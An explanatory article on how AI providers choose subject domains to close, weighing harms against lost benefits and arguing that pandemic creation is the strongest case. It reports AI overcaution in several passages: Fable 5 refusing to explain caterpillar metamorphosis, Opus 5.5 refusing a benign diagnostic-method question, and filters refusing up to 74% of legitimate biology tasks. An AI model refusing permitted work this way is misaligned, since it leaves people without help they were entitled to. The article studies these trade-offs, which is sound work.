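# Choosing which subjects AI tools may answer questions on, with pandemic creation as the subject to exclude

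## What it means to close a subject to an AI tool

Someone who asks a chatbot how vaccines work can expect a full answer. If the same person asks for help making a pathogen (a virus, bacterium or other microbe that causes disease) spread more easily between people, the company that runs the chatbot will want it to decline. Both questions are about biology, and the answers draw on some of the same science. The chatbot treats them differently because the company decided beforehand what it may answer.

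When providers decide which questions an AI tool may answer, they usually treat a whole subject area, such as virology or tax law, as one unit, called a domain. A domain exclusion is a decision that the tool will not give the general public its full answers in a domain. The tool may still give the public partial answers, and some people may still get full ones.

### Why a general model has answers in every subject

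An encyclopedia leaves out a subject unless an editor commissions an entry on it, but excluding a subject from a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, takes effort. The developer trains the model to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of web pages, books, papers and computer code. Predicting the next line of a virology paper or a tax guide takes some knowledge of the subject, so the model learns some virology and some tax law without anyone having chosen either. Further training turns the model into an assistant that answers questions, and the assistant can draw on whatever the model learned earlier.

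Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) observe in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* that the web data that language models are trained on contains much that is irrelevant to any given task or potentially harmful, so a company that wants a narrow tool has to restrict a general one.

Removing a subject from a trained model is difficult because the knowledge is spread across billions of numerical parameters, not stored in one part that could be deleted. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) reviews attempts at such removal, known as unlearning. It reports that capabilities are hard to define and hard to remove without side effects, and that many methods mask the knowledge without erasing it. Developers therefore tend to leave the knowledge in place and control the answers. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) describes refusal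 as the main protection against biological misuse of language models. The developer trains the model itself to decline, and the provider screens requests and answers from outside the model. Without either safeguard, the tool will attempt to answer questions on anything its training covered.

### Which subjects, for whom, and how fully

A provider chooses which domains to close, to whom, and how fully. It can change any one of these choices without changing the others, but public argument about these restrictions tends to conflate them.

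What a model will do can depend on who is using it, so a statement about its behavior is incomplete unless it specifies the user. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released one underlying model in two forms in June 2026. The public received Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, and a small number of trusted partners received Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer, for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic later tested Claude Opus 5.5 on ten multistage hacking exercises, with five attempts at each and safeguards set for different classes of user, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). For a user without verified access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. For verified defenders, they blocked 46 attempts at some point, and the other four succeeded. For approved testing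 teams, which attack systems with the owner's permission, they blocked none, and the model completed 34.

Providers also set stricter limits for some audiences. OpenAI restricts practical information about weapons and security systems for teenage users, and Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* reports that the limits apply even to questions that appear harmless.

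As to how fully a provider closes a domain, outright refusal is only the bluntest option. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to choose between a direct answer, a "safe completion" that stays general and leaves out operational detail, and a refusal that gives a brief reason and suggests alternatives. During training, each response earns a reward

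r = h × s,

where h rates its helpfulness and s its compliance with the safety policy, both between 0 and 1. Take some invented values. A detailed and dangerous answer might rate 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, which earns nothing. A curt refusal that rates 0.1 and 1 earns 0.1, and a general answer that rates 0.6 and 1 earns 0.6. The multiplication thus pushes the model towards the most useful response that the policy allows. OpenAI takes a similar line on violence: in OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, the company undertakes to allow neutral questions with a historical or educational purpose while omitting instructions that could facilitate harm.

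A provider can also use a fallback, in which a weaker model answers the question instead. Anthropic chose this for Claude Fable 5, which it launched with almost all biology queries blocked (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). How much of the subject a fallback closes depends on how capable the weaker model is, and that changes each time the provider replaces it.

### Permitted lists and forbidden lists

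A provider can limit a tool's subjects with either a permitted list or a forbidden list. A permitted list names the domains that the tool may answer questions on and closes all others. An airline's customer-service bot, for example, may answer questions about bookings and baggage but not about philosophy. *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (2024) accordingly defines an off-topic request as one that is irrelevant to the domain or scope in the system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives the model. A forbidden list, which general assistants use, closes only the domains it names.

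Some operators list both permitted and forbidden subjects. A sample rule in *Generative AI Security* (2024) limits a company's bot to discussing the company's own products, and also bars rival products, religion and politics. The second half is redundant if the rule is read strictly. Presumably an operator would include it because conversations drift toward those subjects.

When a user asks a question nobody foresaw, a tool with a list of permitted subjects will refuse it, while a tool with only a list of excluded subjects will answer it, and either can be a mistake. Emde and colleagues give the example of a public health service's advice chatbot that is asked for help with tax fraud, which it is plainly right to refuse. But a patient who asks the same chatbot whether the cost of a hearing aid is tax-deductible would also be refused, for no good reason. The loss is small, because the patient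 can ask elsewhere. Answers on a permitted subject can also be harmful. Emde and colleagues mention a meal-planning tool that produced toxic recipes when users entered toxic ingredients, and providing recipes is arguably what such a tool is for.

An AI tool that refuses only the subjects on a forbidden list will answer questions that nobody foresaw, and in biology this can be a more serious error than refusing them. Casadevall (2025), in *Is pathogen prediction possible?*, recalls learning in medical school around 1980 that retroviruses caused no disease in humans and that coronaviruses were at most a winter nuisance. Within a year researchers had linked a retrovirus to leukaemia, and the first cases of the HIV pandemic, caused by another retrovirus, came soon after. In the first decades of this century, three coronaviruses caused deadly outbreaks and a pandemic. A list of dangerous viruses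 compiled from 1980 textbooks would have omitted both families.

Permitted lists also have a technical advantage, which Emde and colleagues make precise. They divide all possible outputs into a target domain and everything outside it. Much of what lies outside is harmless gibberish, so they mark only part of it as forbidden, but they concede that nobody can specify that part exactly. People can collect examples of the target domain, however, so they train a small "guide" model only on text from that domain. They then compare the probabilities that the large model and the guide assign to an answer. If the large model's probability is too many times higher, the system discards the answer and tries again, and it abstains after a fixed number of failures. A guide trained on medical questions gives a very low probability to advice on tax fraud, even though nobody listed tax fraud as a forbidden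 topic.

Because the guide never reads the user's prompt, the method also sets an upper limit on the probability of any particular off-topic answer, whatever the user types. An operator who handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one such answer a year would need a limit of about one in a billion, by the paper's estimate. In practice, the researchers check this guarantee against only a finite sample of unwanted answers. It is also hard to see how the guarantee would carry over to a general assistant, whose target domain is nearly everything people write about. The only practical choice for such a tool is a list of forbidden subjects, which will have gaps.

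### Judging the domain or judging the request

After a provider forbids a domain, it still has to choose whether to treat every virology question alike or to look at each request and try to separate the harmless from the harmful.

This choice is hard because knowledge and work can be dual-use, meaning that they serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen that the vaccine protects against. Wybitul gives the example of a student who might ask which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognize. A vaccine designer needs to know this, and someone with bad intentions might too. Whether an answer does harm depends on who asked and why, which the text of the question doesn't show. A system that judges request by request can try to infer the purpose from the conversation, but the user can make one up.

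A request's wording can mislead in other ways. Yuan and colleagues show two prompts that sought the same information about igniting a firework material. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered the neutrally phrased one and refused the one that sounded more suspicious. They propose judging the answer instead of the request, based on whether it would materially lower the barrier to harm. They cite a rule of never answering virology requests as an example of excessive caution. But judging a single exchange may not be enough because, as OpenAI points out, a message can seem harmless on its own when the longer conversation does not.

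A domain-level rule avoids guesswork about motives, but it refuses students as well as attackers. Wybitul estimates from Anthropic's usage data that requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect about 0.85% of an assistant's queries. The rule would add little friction for the service as a whole, but it could affect most of the questions an infectious-disease researcher asks in a working day.

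Either kind of rule produces two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless request that a safeguard blocks. NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026) covered one example, based on users' reports that the model would not explain how a caterpillar becomes a butterfly. A false negative is a harmful request that a safeguard lets through. This would have happened in the opening example if a chatbot had given real help to the person who wanted a pathogen to spread better.

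Providers can miss fewer harmful requests by accepting more false positives. Anthropic does this with its safeguard classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that read requests or answers and block those in an excluded domain. It deliberately sets them to block some requests that are probably benign, and calls this band of requests a safety margin.

Wintermute and colleagues measured how often AI tools refuse legitimate biology tasks and how often they let hazardous ones through. They tested 16 combinations of model and software on 61 legitimate tasks adapted from published research and 46 fictional tasks that concealed a hazard. Refusal rates ran from 7% to 74% on the legitimate tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones, so even the strictest combination let through more than a third of the hazardous attempts. Combinations that refused more hazardous tasks also tended to refuse more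 legitimate ones, with a correlation of 0.91. The researchers attribute this to filters reacting more to words such as "pathogen" than to the biology of the task. If they are right, safeguards meant to judge individual requests were behaving much like a crude rule about the whole subject. The percentages do not carry over to everyday use, because the team picked legitimate tasks that often sounded risky and wrote the hazardous ones to look ordinary.

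### What a closed subject withholds

Closing a subject to an AI tool is worthwhile only to the extent that the tool's answers would have helped people do more than they could with other sources. This gain in ability is usually called uplift. Researchers often use the internet as the comparison. For example, the paper by Zhang and colleagues quoted in Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* tests whether people perform better than with "internet-only resources". Someone who completes a tax return correctly with a chatbot, but would have done equally well with the tax authority's website, has received no uplift.

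Those other sources now include other AI models, some of which no provider controls. A hosted model, such as ChatGPT, runs on the provider's computers, so the provider sees each request and can block it. An open-weight model, such as one of DeepSeek's V4 models, has parameters that anyone can download, run and retrain, and its developer cannot block requests to a private copy.

*Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a post on the researcher's blog bede.im, compares how two hosted Claude models and four open-weight models responded to a benign question about a diagnostic laboratory method. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while the older Opus 5 and all four open-weight models answered. A molecular biologist scored the best open-weight answers at 85% and Opus 5's at 75%. The comparison used one harmless question and one grader, so it reveals little about how the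 same models would handle a dangerous question. It does show that someone refused an answer by one provider may still be able to get it elsewhere.

### Which pathogens could cause a pandemic

Most pathogens, including many that kill, cannot cause a pandemic. *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention* defines a pandemic by global spread with sustained human-to-human transmission. A high death toll is not enough, and *Global surveillance, travel, and trade during a pandemic* cites the World Health Organization as saying that the disease must also be transmissible. Tetanus can kill, but it does not spread from person to person. Rabies is almost always fatal once symptoms appear, but people catch it from animals and hardly ever from each other. Fungi have rarely caused pandemics, and *Confronting the known unknown* attributes this mainly to how seldom they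 pass between people through the air.

The few dangerous pathogens differ from the rest in their ability to spread between people. Pandemic creation therefore means making, acquiring or altering a pathogen so that it could spread widely among people. The term covers much less than biology, and less than even the study of deadly microbes. A question about how vaccines work falls well outside it.

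## A test for choosing which subjects to close

Closing a domain prevents some harm and takes away some benefit. A provider can write the comparison as an inequality and close the domain when

s × N × Δp × H > B.

N is the number of people or groups who attempt to do harm in a year with the help of answers from the domain. Δp ("delta p") measures uplift as the chance that an attempt succeeds with the tool's answers minus the chance that it succeeds without them. H is the harm that one successful attempt does. s, between 0 and 1, is the share of this added misuse that the closure stops. It falls below 1 when attackers get past the safeguards or find the same help elsewhere. B is the legitimate benefit that users lose in a year, even after using whatever substitutes they can find. H and B need a common unit, usually money.

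The left side is the harm that closure prevents in an average year. Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability p using other sources alone, and with probability p + Δp when the tool answers freely. With the tool answering freely, N attempts produce N × (p + Δp) successes on average. A perfect closure would reduce this to N × p, and an imperfect one removes only the share s of the difference, N × Δp. Because p cancels out, harm that would have happened anyway does not count in favor of closure.

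A rival chatbot that answers the same questions lowers both s, because attackers can switch to it, and B, because students can too. The availability of substitutes is therefore an argument against closure only if someone shows that attackers switch more easily than legitimate users do. An analyst also has to count each substitute only once. If the researchers who measured Δp let their comparison group use the rival chatbot, lowering s for the same chatbot would understate the harm prevented.

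### A rare catastrophe and a common fraud

The numbers in this table are invented. The first domain is consumer law, which some people misuse to make false refund claims. The second is an area of virology that could help someone create a pandemic.

| Domain | N | Δp | H | s | Harm prevented a year | B | Close? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer law | 100,000 | 1 in 50 | $500 | 0.5 | $500,000 | $20 million | No |
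| Virology | 10 | 1 in 10,000 | $10 trillion | 0.5 | $5 billion | $1 billion | Yes |
| Virology, Δp ten times lower | 10 | 1 in 100,000 | $10 trillion | 0.5 | $500 million | $1 billion | No |
| Virology, Δp ten times higher | 10 | 1 in 1,000 | $10 trillion | 0.5 | $50 billion | $1 billion | Yes |

Letting AI tools answer questions on consumer law adds 2,000 successful frauds a year, while letting them answer questions on virology adds an average of one pandemic every thousand years. Closing virology still prevents ten thousand times as much harm as closing consumer law, because one pandemic does far more harm than one fraud.

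The result for virology is sensitive to Δp. If Δp is ten times lower, closure costs twice as much as it saves. Closure breaks even when Δp equals B ÷ (s × N × H), which here is 1 in 50,000. The decision on consumer law is much less sensitive, since even a tenfold rise in Δp would bring the harm prevented to only $5 million, a quarter of the benefit lost.

N, H and Δp are multiplied together, so a tenfold error in any of them would matter equally. But Δp is the term that changes with each new model, and nobody can measure it directly at this scale, because researchers would need around 50,000 real attempts to expect a single extra success at the break-even rate. They have to test people on smaller tasks and infer Δp from the results.

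### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $10 trillion as equal to a certain loss of $10 billion, but in practice the two call for different behavior. A provider that leaves consumer law open and sees fraud rise can learn from the modest harm and close the subject the next month. With pandemic creation, the first clear sign of a mistake might be the pandemic. A provider can also reopen a closed subject later, but it cannot take back an answer. Both points favor closing somewhat earlier than the inequality alone would suggest, while evidence about Δp is still coming in. They do not settle the matter, because lost benefits can be irreversible too, as when patients die during a two-year delay in a treatment that would have helped them.

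A single figure for Δp also hides how uncertain the estimate may be. Suppose a provider is 90% confident that Δp for the virology domain is one in a million, and gives a 10% chance to one in a thousand. At the likelier figure, closure prevents only $50 million of harm a year, which is too little to justify it. But the average of the two, weighted by confidence, is about one in ten thousand, and at that value the provider should close the domain, even though it is 90% confident that the domain is not worth closing. The arithmetic is sound, and the same arithmetic leads people to insure their houses. However, the decision then depends almost entirely on the pessimistic 10%, which is the part of the estimate with the least evidence behind it.

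The formula adds up harms and benefits without regard to who bears them. A pandemic would harm people all over the world who had never used an AI tool. Researchers and students, and later patients, would lose the benefits of a closed subject. The provider bears little of either loss directly, apart from lost sales and damage to its reputation, so a company that considered only its own finances could close too many subjects or too few. Measuring harm in money can also distort the result by counting a death in a rich country for more than a death in a poor one.

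Finally, the inequality assumes a fixed boundary for the domain. A provider that closes all of biology will stop more misuse than one that closes a narrow part of virology, but will also lose far more benefit. A provider can choose the boundary by comparing the extra harm prevented with the extra benefit lost each time the boundary moves outward.

### Expected value and precaution

The inequality multiplies chances by consequences, which is expected-value reasoning. Precautionary reasoning starts from the worst outcome instead. Its best-known statement is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the 1992 United Nations environment conference. Under the declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Applied strictly to AI tools, this principle would require a provider to close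 a domain once there is a credible route from answers in that domain to a catastrophe, and to keep it closed until someone shows that the route does not exist.

Expected value and strict precaution give the same result for most subjects. Both would leave consumer law open and, at the middle value of Δp in the table, close virology. They differ on the third row, where the harm is vast, the added chance of it is tiny and legitimate users would lose a lot if the subject were closed. Expected value leaves that subject open, whereas strict precaution closes it because the route to a pandemic still exists.

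Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that precaution itself creates risks, so a principle that forbids serious risks can forbid every available choice. His objection applies to virology, because closing the subject might delay a vaccine against a natural pandemic, which is also a catastrophe. A provider that looks only at worst cases then has a catastrophe on each side and can't choose between them without asking how likely each is, which brings it back to expected value.

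In practice, expected value and precaution differ less than this suggests. When a provider is honest about how uncertain Δp is, the high estimates dominate the average, and an expected-value calculation starts to give precautionary results. The two still differ on the burden of proof. Under precaution, the people who want a subject open have to make their case first, whereas an expected-value calculation uses the better estimate, whoever produced it.

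### Harm from true information

Well before chatbots existed, philosophers were asking when knowledge does harm. In his 2011 paper *Information Hazards*, Nick Bostrom, then at the University of Oxford, introduced the term "information hazard" for a risk that arises when true information spreads and causes harm, or enables someone to cause it.

Bostrom classified information hazards partly by the form the information takes. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the plans for a nuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that is dangerous even without the details, such as using nuclear fission to make a bomb. An attention hazard arises when pointing to a fact that is already public helps an adversary pick it out from everything else in print.

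Attention hazards matter particularly for AI tools because they explain how an answer can raise Δp even when every fact in it is already in a library. Someone with little training may not know which of ten thousand papers matters, and a tool that can sort them gives real help. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company released only to selected partners that April, gives some evidence of this. Biology experts who tested the model found it strong at drawing together published work, potentially across several fields, and weak where a task needed a new approach. Closing a subject can also create an attention hazard, since a detailed public list of forbidden questions would show attackers where to look. This is a reason to describe closed domains in broad terms.

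Many of Bostrom's categories have nothing to do with weapons, such as the harm to a company when rivals learn its trade secrets or the loss to a filmgoer who hears the ending in advance. His paper classifies hazards but gives no rule for deciding when one is bad enough to justify withholding the information.

Emde and colleagues, whose method keeps a narrow tool on its permitted subjects, suggest that before forbidding an off-topic output, an operator ask whether an adversary would have a motive to produce it and whether it could harm users, the operator or anyone else. The operator may want protection if either answer is yes, and can leave the output alone if both are no. A medical chatbot that repeats "The sky is blue" three times is off topic, but nobody would have a motive to make it do so, and nobody would be harmed. For instructions on committing tax fraud, both answers are yes. A love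 poem is harmless to read, but many people might ask for one, and the operator would pay for the computing, so it may choose to forbid poems too.

The first question is about N in the inequality and the second is about H, but neither covers Δp or B. This hardly matters for a narrow tool, because B is close to zero, but it matters a great deal for a general assistant. Adversaries have a motive to ask about locks, medicines, banking and crowds, and answers on any of these could hurt someone, so using only these two questions would close most of the subjects people use the assistant for. Emde and colleagues describe the questions as practical considerations, not universal rules.

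### How OpenAI and Anthropic set their thresholds

The large developers use stricter filters. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company picks the risks it follows most closely, which it calls Tracked Categories. A risk has to meet five criteria:

1. Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path from the AI capability to severe harm.
2. Measurable: tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely track the potential for that harm.
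3. Severe: the harm would mean death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
4. Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost or with that kind of actor, using tools from about 2021 and no advanced AI.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nothing feasible could stop it from following.

Three categories meet OpenAI's criteria: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability of AI systems to speed up AI research). OpenAI lists nuclear and radiological weapons separately, among risks that do not yet meet the criteria.

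These criteria cover much of the inequality. Severity corresponds to H, and a plausible path and a net new outcome together mean that Δp is above zero. The fifth criterion covers irreversibility, which the formula leaves out. No criterion covers B, which makes sense if tracking a risk is only the first step. Tracking obliges OpenAI to test its models and prepare safeguards, but it does not by itself close a subject.

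The measurability criterion is in tension with precaution because it excludes dangers that nobody knows how to test for, however grave they might be. OpenAI's requirement is understandable, since a threshold without a test would never trigger anything.

Each Tracked Category has two thresholds. For biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives meaningful help to a novice (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) in creating a known threat. It reaches Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole process through connected equipment without human intervention. OpenAI has to put strong safeguards against misuse in place before releasing a model that reaches High, and if a model reaches Critical, it has to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

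This version of the framework dates from April 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said it was still the foundation of the company's approach to the most serious risks. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework after its Astra model came near the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

Anthropic also has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which its system card labels CB-1 and CB-2. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, has the newest wording. A model crosses CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain weapons and use them, where the weapons already exist in some form and have serious potential for catastrophic damage. A model crosses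 CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts whose absence is now the main obstacle to making new weapons with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. Anthropic is thinking of a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programs, which would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred specialists in the world.

The April wording of CB-2 referred to models that could "significantly help" capable teams cause catastrophes far worse than COVID-19. Anthropic admitted that, read literally, the phrase already covered Mythos Preview and many other models, because they made such teams more productive in general. The July wording instead requires that a model substitute for a specialist, which takes a larger Δp, and lowers the required harm to the level of COVID-19.

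Both companies' lower thresholds describe a large pool of possible attackers, each with a poor chance of success. Their upper thresholds describe a few capable teams and a more harmful weapon. The product N × Δp × H could be large in either case, but the thresholds lead to different closures. At CB-1, Anthropic commits to safeguard classifiers, with exemptions for trusted users. At CB-2, it commits to protections at least as strong over a wider set of uses, so more of biology would be closed to the public.

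Anthropic's handling of CB-1 is precautionary in practice. It found it hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview had crossed the threshold, and applied the classifiers anyway. It judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. But the policy's stated aim, that Anthropic's models should bring the world at large more benefits than costs, is framed in terms of expected value.

OpenAI's thresholds compare a model with the tools of 2021, and Anthropic's compare it with the best AI models of 2023. A fixed baseline lets a company compare its models from year to year, but it ignores everything that has become available since, including newer open-weight models. A model can therefore cross a threshold while offering an attacker little beyond what a free download would. In the inequality, only s corrects for this. Anthropic also argues that the overall risk depends on all developers, so the world may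 be no safer if one holds back while others go ahead with weak protections. The company gives this as its reason for separating what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

### What providers close now, and why

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists four closed areas for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, the company's strongest publicly available models: offensive cybersecurity, a large fraction of dual-use biology, attempts to copy the model, and a narrow set of tasks in developing advanced language models. Anthropic explains on the same page that users could misuse the models for large-scale cyberattacks or biological weapons, but this reason plainly covers only the first two areas.

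Biology passes the test mainly because H is large. Attempts may be few and the uplift uncertain, but a pathogen that spreads can do harm out of all proportion to the effort behind it. B is also large. The closed area includes virology, toxicology, drug design and molecular design, and Anthropic does not recommend the two models for professional biology research or drug development. The fallback reduces the loss, because Claude Opus 5 answers many of the blocked questions.

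Both companies' policies put chemical and biological weapons in the same category, but the case for closing the subject of chemical weapons is weaker. A toxic chemical does not reproduce or pass from one victim to the next, so H is usually smaller. OpenAI prioritizes biological tests because it considers biological threats potentially more severe, and it uses the results as an indicator for the whole category. For chemical risks, Anthropic combines general monitoring with blocks on the highest-priority weapons content that has no legitimate use, which is a much narrower closure than it applies to biology.

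Offensive cybersecurity passes for different reasons. Attempts are frequent, so N is high, and an AI tool can both explain an attack and carry it out. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, describes the first model the company has placed at its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Most successful attacks do limited damage, and victims can repair their systems. The exceptions are attacks on military or industrial systems, which OpenAI's framework lists among possible catastrophes.

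The benefit lost is probably higher in cybersecurity than in any other closed domain, because defenders look for the same flaws as attackers. Fable 5 can help with routine security work, but Anthropic warns users to expect a high rate of fallbacks. Its billing rules also hint that false positives are more common in cybersecurity than in biology, copying and model development. Anthropic charges for certain requests that it blocks before the model produces any output, but only in those three domains, where it says false positives are rarest.

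A developer can also close a domain when its formal thresholds do not require it. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026 largely because of the model's hacking ability, and says the decision did not stem from its scaling policy's requirements.

Attempts to copy the model harm Anthropic most directly, and that harm belongs with the trade secrets in Bostrom's classification. In distillation, a developer trains one AI model on the answers of another, which gives it some of the other model's abilities at a fraction of the cost. The public could be harmed too, because a copy might lack the original's safeguards, which would lower s for every other closed subject. The inequality holds even if that argument is only partly right. Few members of the public have a legitimate use for copying the model, so B is close to zero and a modest harm is enough to satisfy the inequality,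 as with the medical chatbot and the love poems.

The restriction on AI development is the hardest to classify. It covers subjects such as the infrastructure for training a model across many computers and the design of specialized chips. Public safety is one possible ground for it. The Anthropic policy sets a threshold for automated research, on the reasoning that AI that speeds up AI development could bring on many other threats very quickly. OpenAI tracks the same danger, but at the High level for self-improvement, its framework requires better security for the model and not the safeguards against customer misuse that it requires for biology and cybersecurity.

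The other possible reason is competition, since the people most likely to ask about such things include Anthropic's rivals. A rival's lost progress is part of B when B is measured for society as a whole, but Anthropic itself gains from that loss. Without a fuller explanation from the company, outsiders cannot tell how much weight it gives each reason.

### Google's election limits of 2024

Companies sometimes close a subject without any attacker in mind. In 2024, with elections due in India, the United States and many other countries, Google restricted the election-related questions that its Gemini chatbot would answer. Google said it did this out of caution, and Gemini referred users to Google Search instead.

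The main worry here was that the tool itself would make mistakes, such as giving a voter a false date or an unfair account of a candidate. The inequality covers this if N is the number of questions and Δp is the chance that an answer misleads someone. Each error would do little damage, but the tool could make very many in the same few weeks, and a repeated error could affect a close result. B was small for simple facts, because voters could easily look them up with the search engine. It was larger for anyone who wanted to compare two parties' policies.

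Deliberate persuasion is the more worrying election harm, but OpenAI stopped tracking it as a risk category. Its first framework included persuasion, and the 2025 version dropped it. OpenAI said persuasion did not fit the new criteria, and now handles it through general rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The blogger thezvi rejects that reasoning in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He accepts that many aspects of persuasion call for a response from society, but does not think this excuses the company. He points out that the old Critical threshold described a model able to convince almost anyone to act against their own interest.

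A model that powerful would surely be capable of severe harm, so the objection to dropping the category has some merit. But it is a weaker argument for closing a subject, because a tool can persuade people in a conversation about any topic, from immigration to the price of eggs. A provider that refused every question about candidates and voting would block many honest voters and still leave most of the opportunities to sway them.

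## Why pandemic creation is the strongest case for closure

The knowledge that would help someone create a pandemic sits in a small part of biology, so it is easier to close off than political persuasion, which a chatbot can attempt in a conversation about almost anything. One success could also kill millions of people. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has pressed this case since at least 2023. In *Large Language Models and Biological Misuse*, Esvelt (2025) told the California Assembly that society was dangerously exposed to pandemics even without AI. He argued that language models were adding to the danger by giving expert-level advice, and that substantial uplift was likely within one to three years if progress continued at the same pace. He also told legislators that safeguards can be specific to a field, so virology can be restricted without restricting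 everything else.

The argument has five premises, and some are much firmer than others.

### From one release to a pandemic

A pathogen that spreads can kill many more people without further work from the attacker, because each victim can pass it on, whereas killing ten times as many people with bombs takes bigger bombs or more of them. If every infected person infects two others, the tenth round of infection has about a thousand new cases and the twentieth about a million. Real outbreaks slow as people become immune or stay at home, but they can still become enormous. The World Health Organization estimated that the COVID-19 pandemic led, directly or indirectly, to about 14.9 million deaths in 2020 and 2021.

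Biologists disagree about how bad a deliberate pandemic could be. In a September 2026 post quoted in Noahpinion's *AI biosecurity*, Esvelt asked colleagues not to claim with confidence that nothing biological could bring down civilization. He conceded that any one design might fail, as most projects in biology do, but argued that enough attempts would still add up to a serious problem. According to the same blog, a number of biologists have pushed back. The case for closure does not depend on Esvelt being right about civilization, because a repeat of COVID-19 would do enough harm to justify it.

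Nobody can recall a pathogen after its release, and a virus that spreads among people can circulate for decades. Humanity has eradicated only one human disease, smallpox, and the final campaign took about ten years with a vaccine that was already more than 150 years old. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, a blog summary of research at the American institute RAND, reports the team's conclusion that biology currently favors the attacker, because a single pathogen that slips through could cause a global catastrophe. The one advantage the team found for defenders is that they have more money and better facilities and can draw on open science, whereas attackers have to hide. That advantage could shrink as biotechnology gets cheaper.

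Defenses also take months to prepare. Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorized the first fully tested vaccine that December. By then, countries had reported about 1.5 million deaths. Governments and vaccine developers have since set a target of 100 days, which would still give a fast-moving virus more than three months to spread. Esvelt doubts that vaccines would work at all against an adversary who could keep producing new variants. Still, this premise is the most likely to weaken with time, because AI can speed up vaccine design too, and Noahpinion's list of other defenses includes early warning systems and sterilizing indoor air, which would work even against a virus nobody had seen before.

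The fourth premise is that few members of the public need the dangerous answers. Esvelt's group asked experts which topics mattered most for large-scale misuse, then searched the literature for those topics. The papers they found made up about 1% of PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, so a tool closed on all of them could still draw on the other 99%. But PubMed lists roughly 40 million publications, which makes that 1% about 400,000 papers, and their readers include vaccine developers. The premise holds for the public at large, though closure could be a heavy loss for infectious-disease researchers.

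More people become able to start a pandemic as expertise becomes easier to get. Esvelt told the Assembly that thousands of people already have the skills to make an infectious virus. No one is known to have used those skills to start a pandemic, probably in part because very few people want to. If one skilled person in a million would try, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance of at least one attempt is about 1% among 10,000 skilled people and about 63% among a million. AI can therefore raise the risk by giving more people the skills, even if no one becomes more malicious.

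The Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) supports the premise that expertise is getting easier to obtain. It reports that language models can now give meaningful technical guidance on engineering pathogens, and that biological design tools (AI models trained on biological data) can design new proteins and predict how genetic changes will affect an organism.

In the inequality, easier access to expertise raises Δp for people who would have tried anyway. It may also raise N, since people rarely attempt what they believe is beyond them. If an attempt would not have happened without the tool, its baseline chance of success is zero, so its whole chance of success counts as added harm.

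### The Forecasting Research Institute's estimate

Researchers have asked people to estimate how much AI adds to the risk of a pandemic, which nobody can observe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarizes a 2025 study that the institute called the largest of its kind. The study recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, along with 22 generalists who had done well in forecasting tournaments. The experts included faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories, think-tank researchers and people who had attended workshops on AI and biosecurity. Twenty-seven of the experts had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

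The institute asked each participant to estimate the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. It then asked how that chance would change in 13 scenarios where AI reached a particular level of ability, and in others where governments and companies adopted safeguards.

The median expert put the baseline risk of such an epidemic at 0.3% a year. That rose to 1.5% a year in a scenario where AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to troubleshoot virology experiments. The generalists gave similar answers. Most participants did not expect AI to do this well until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

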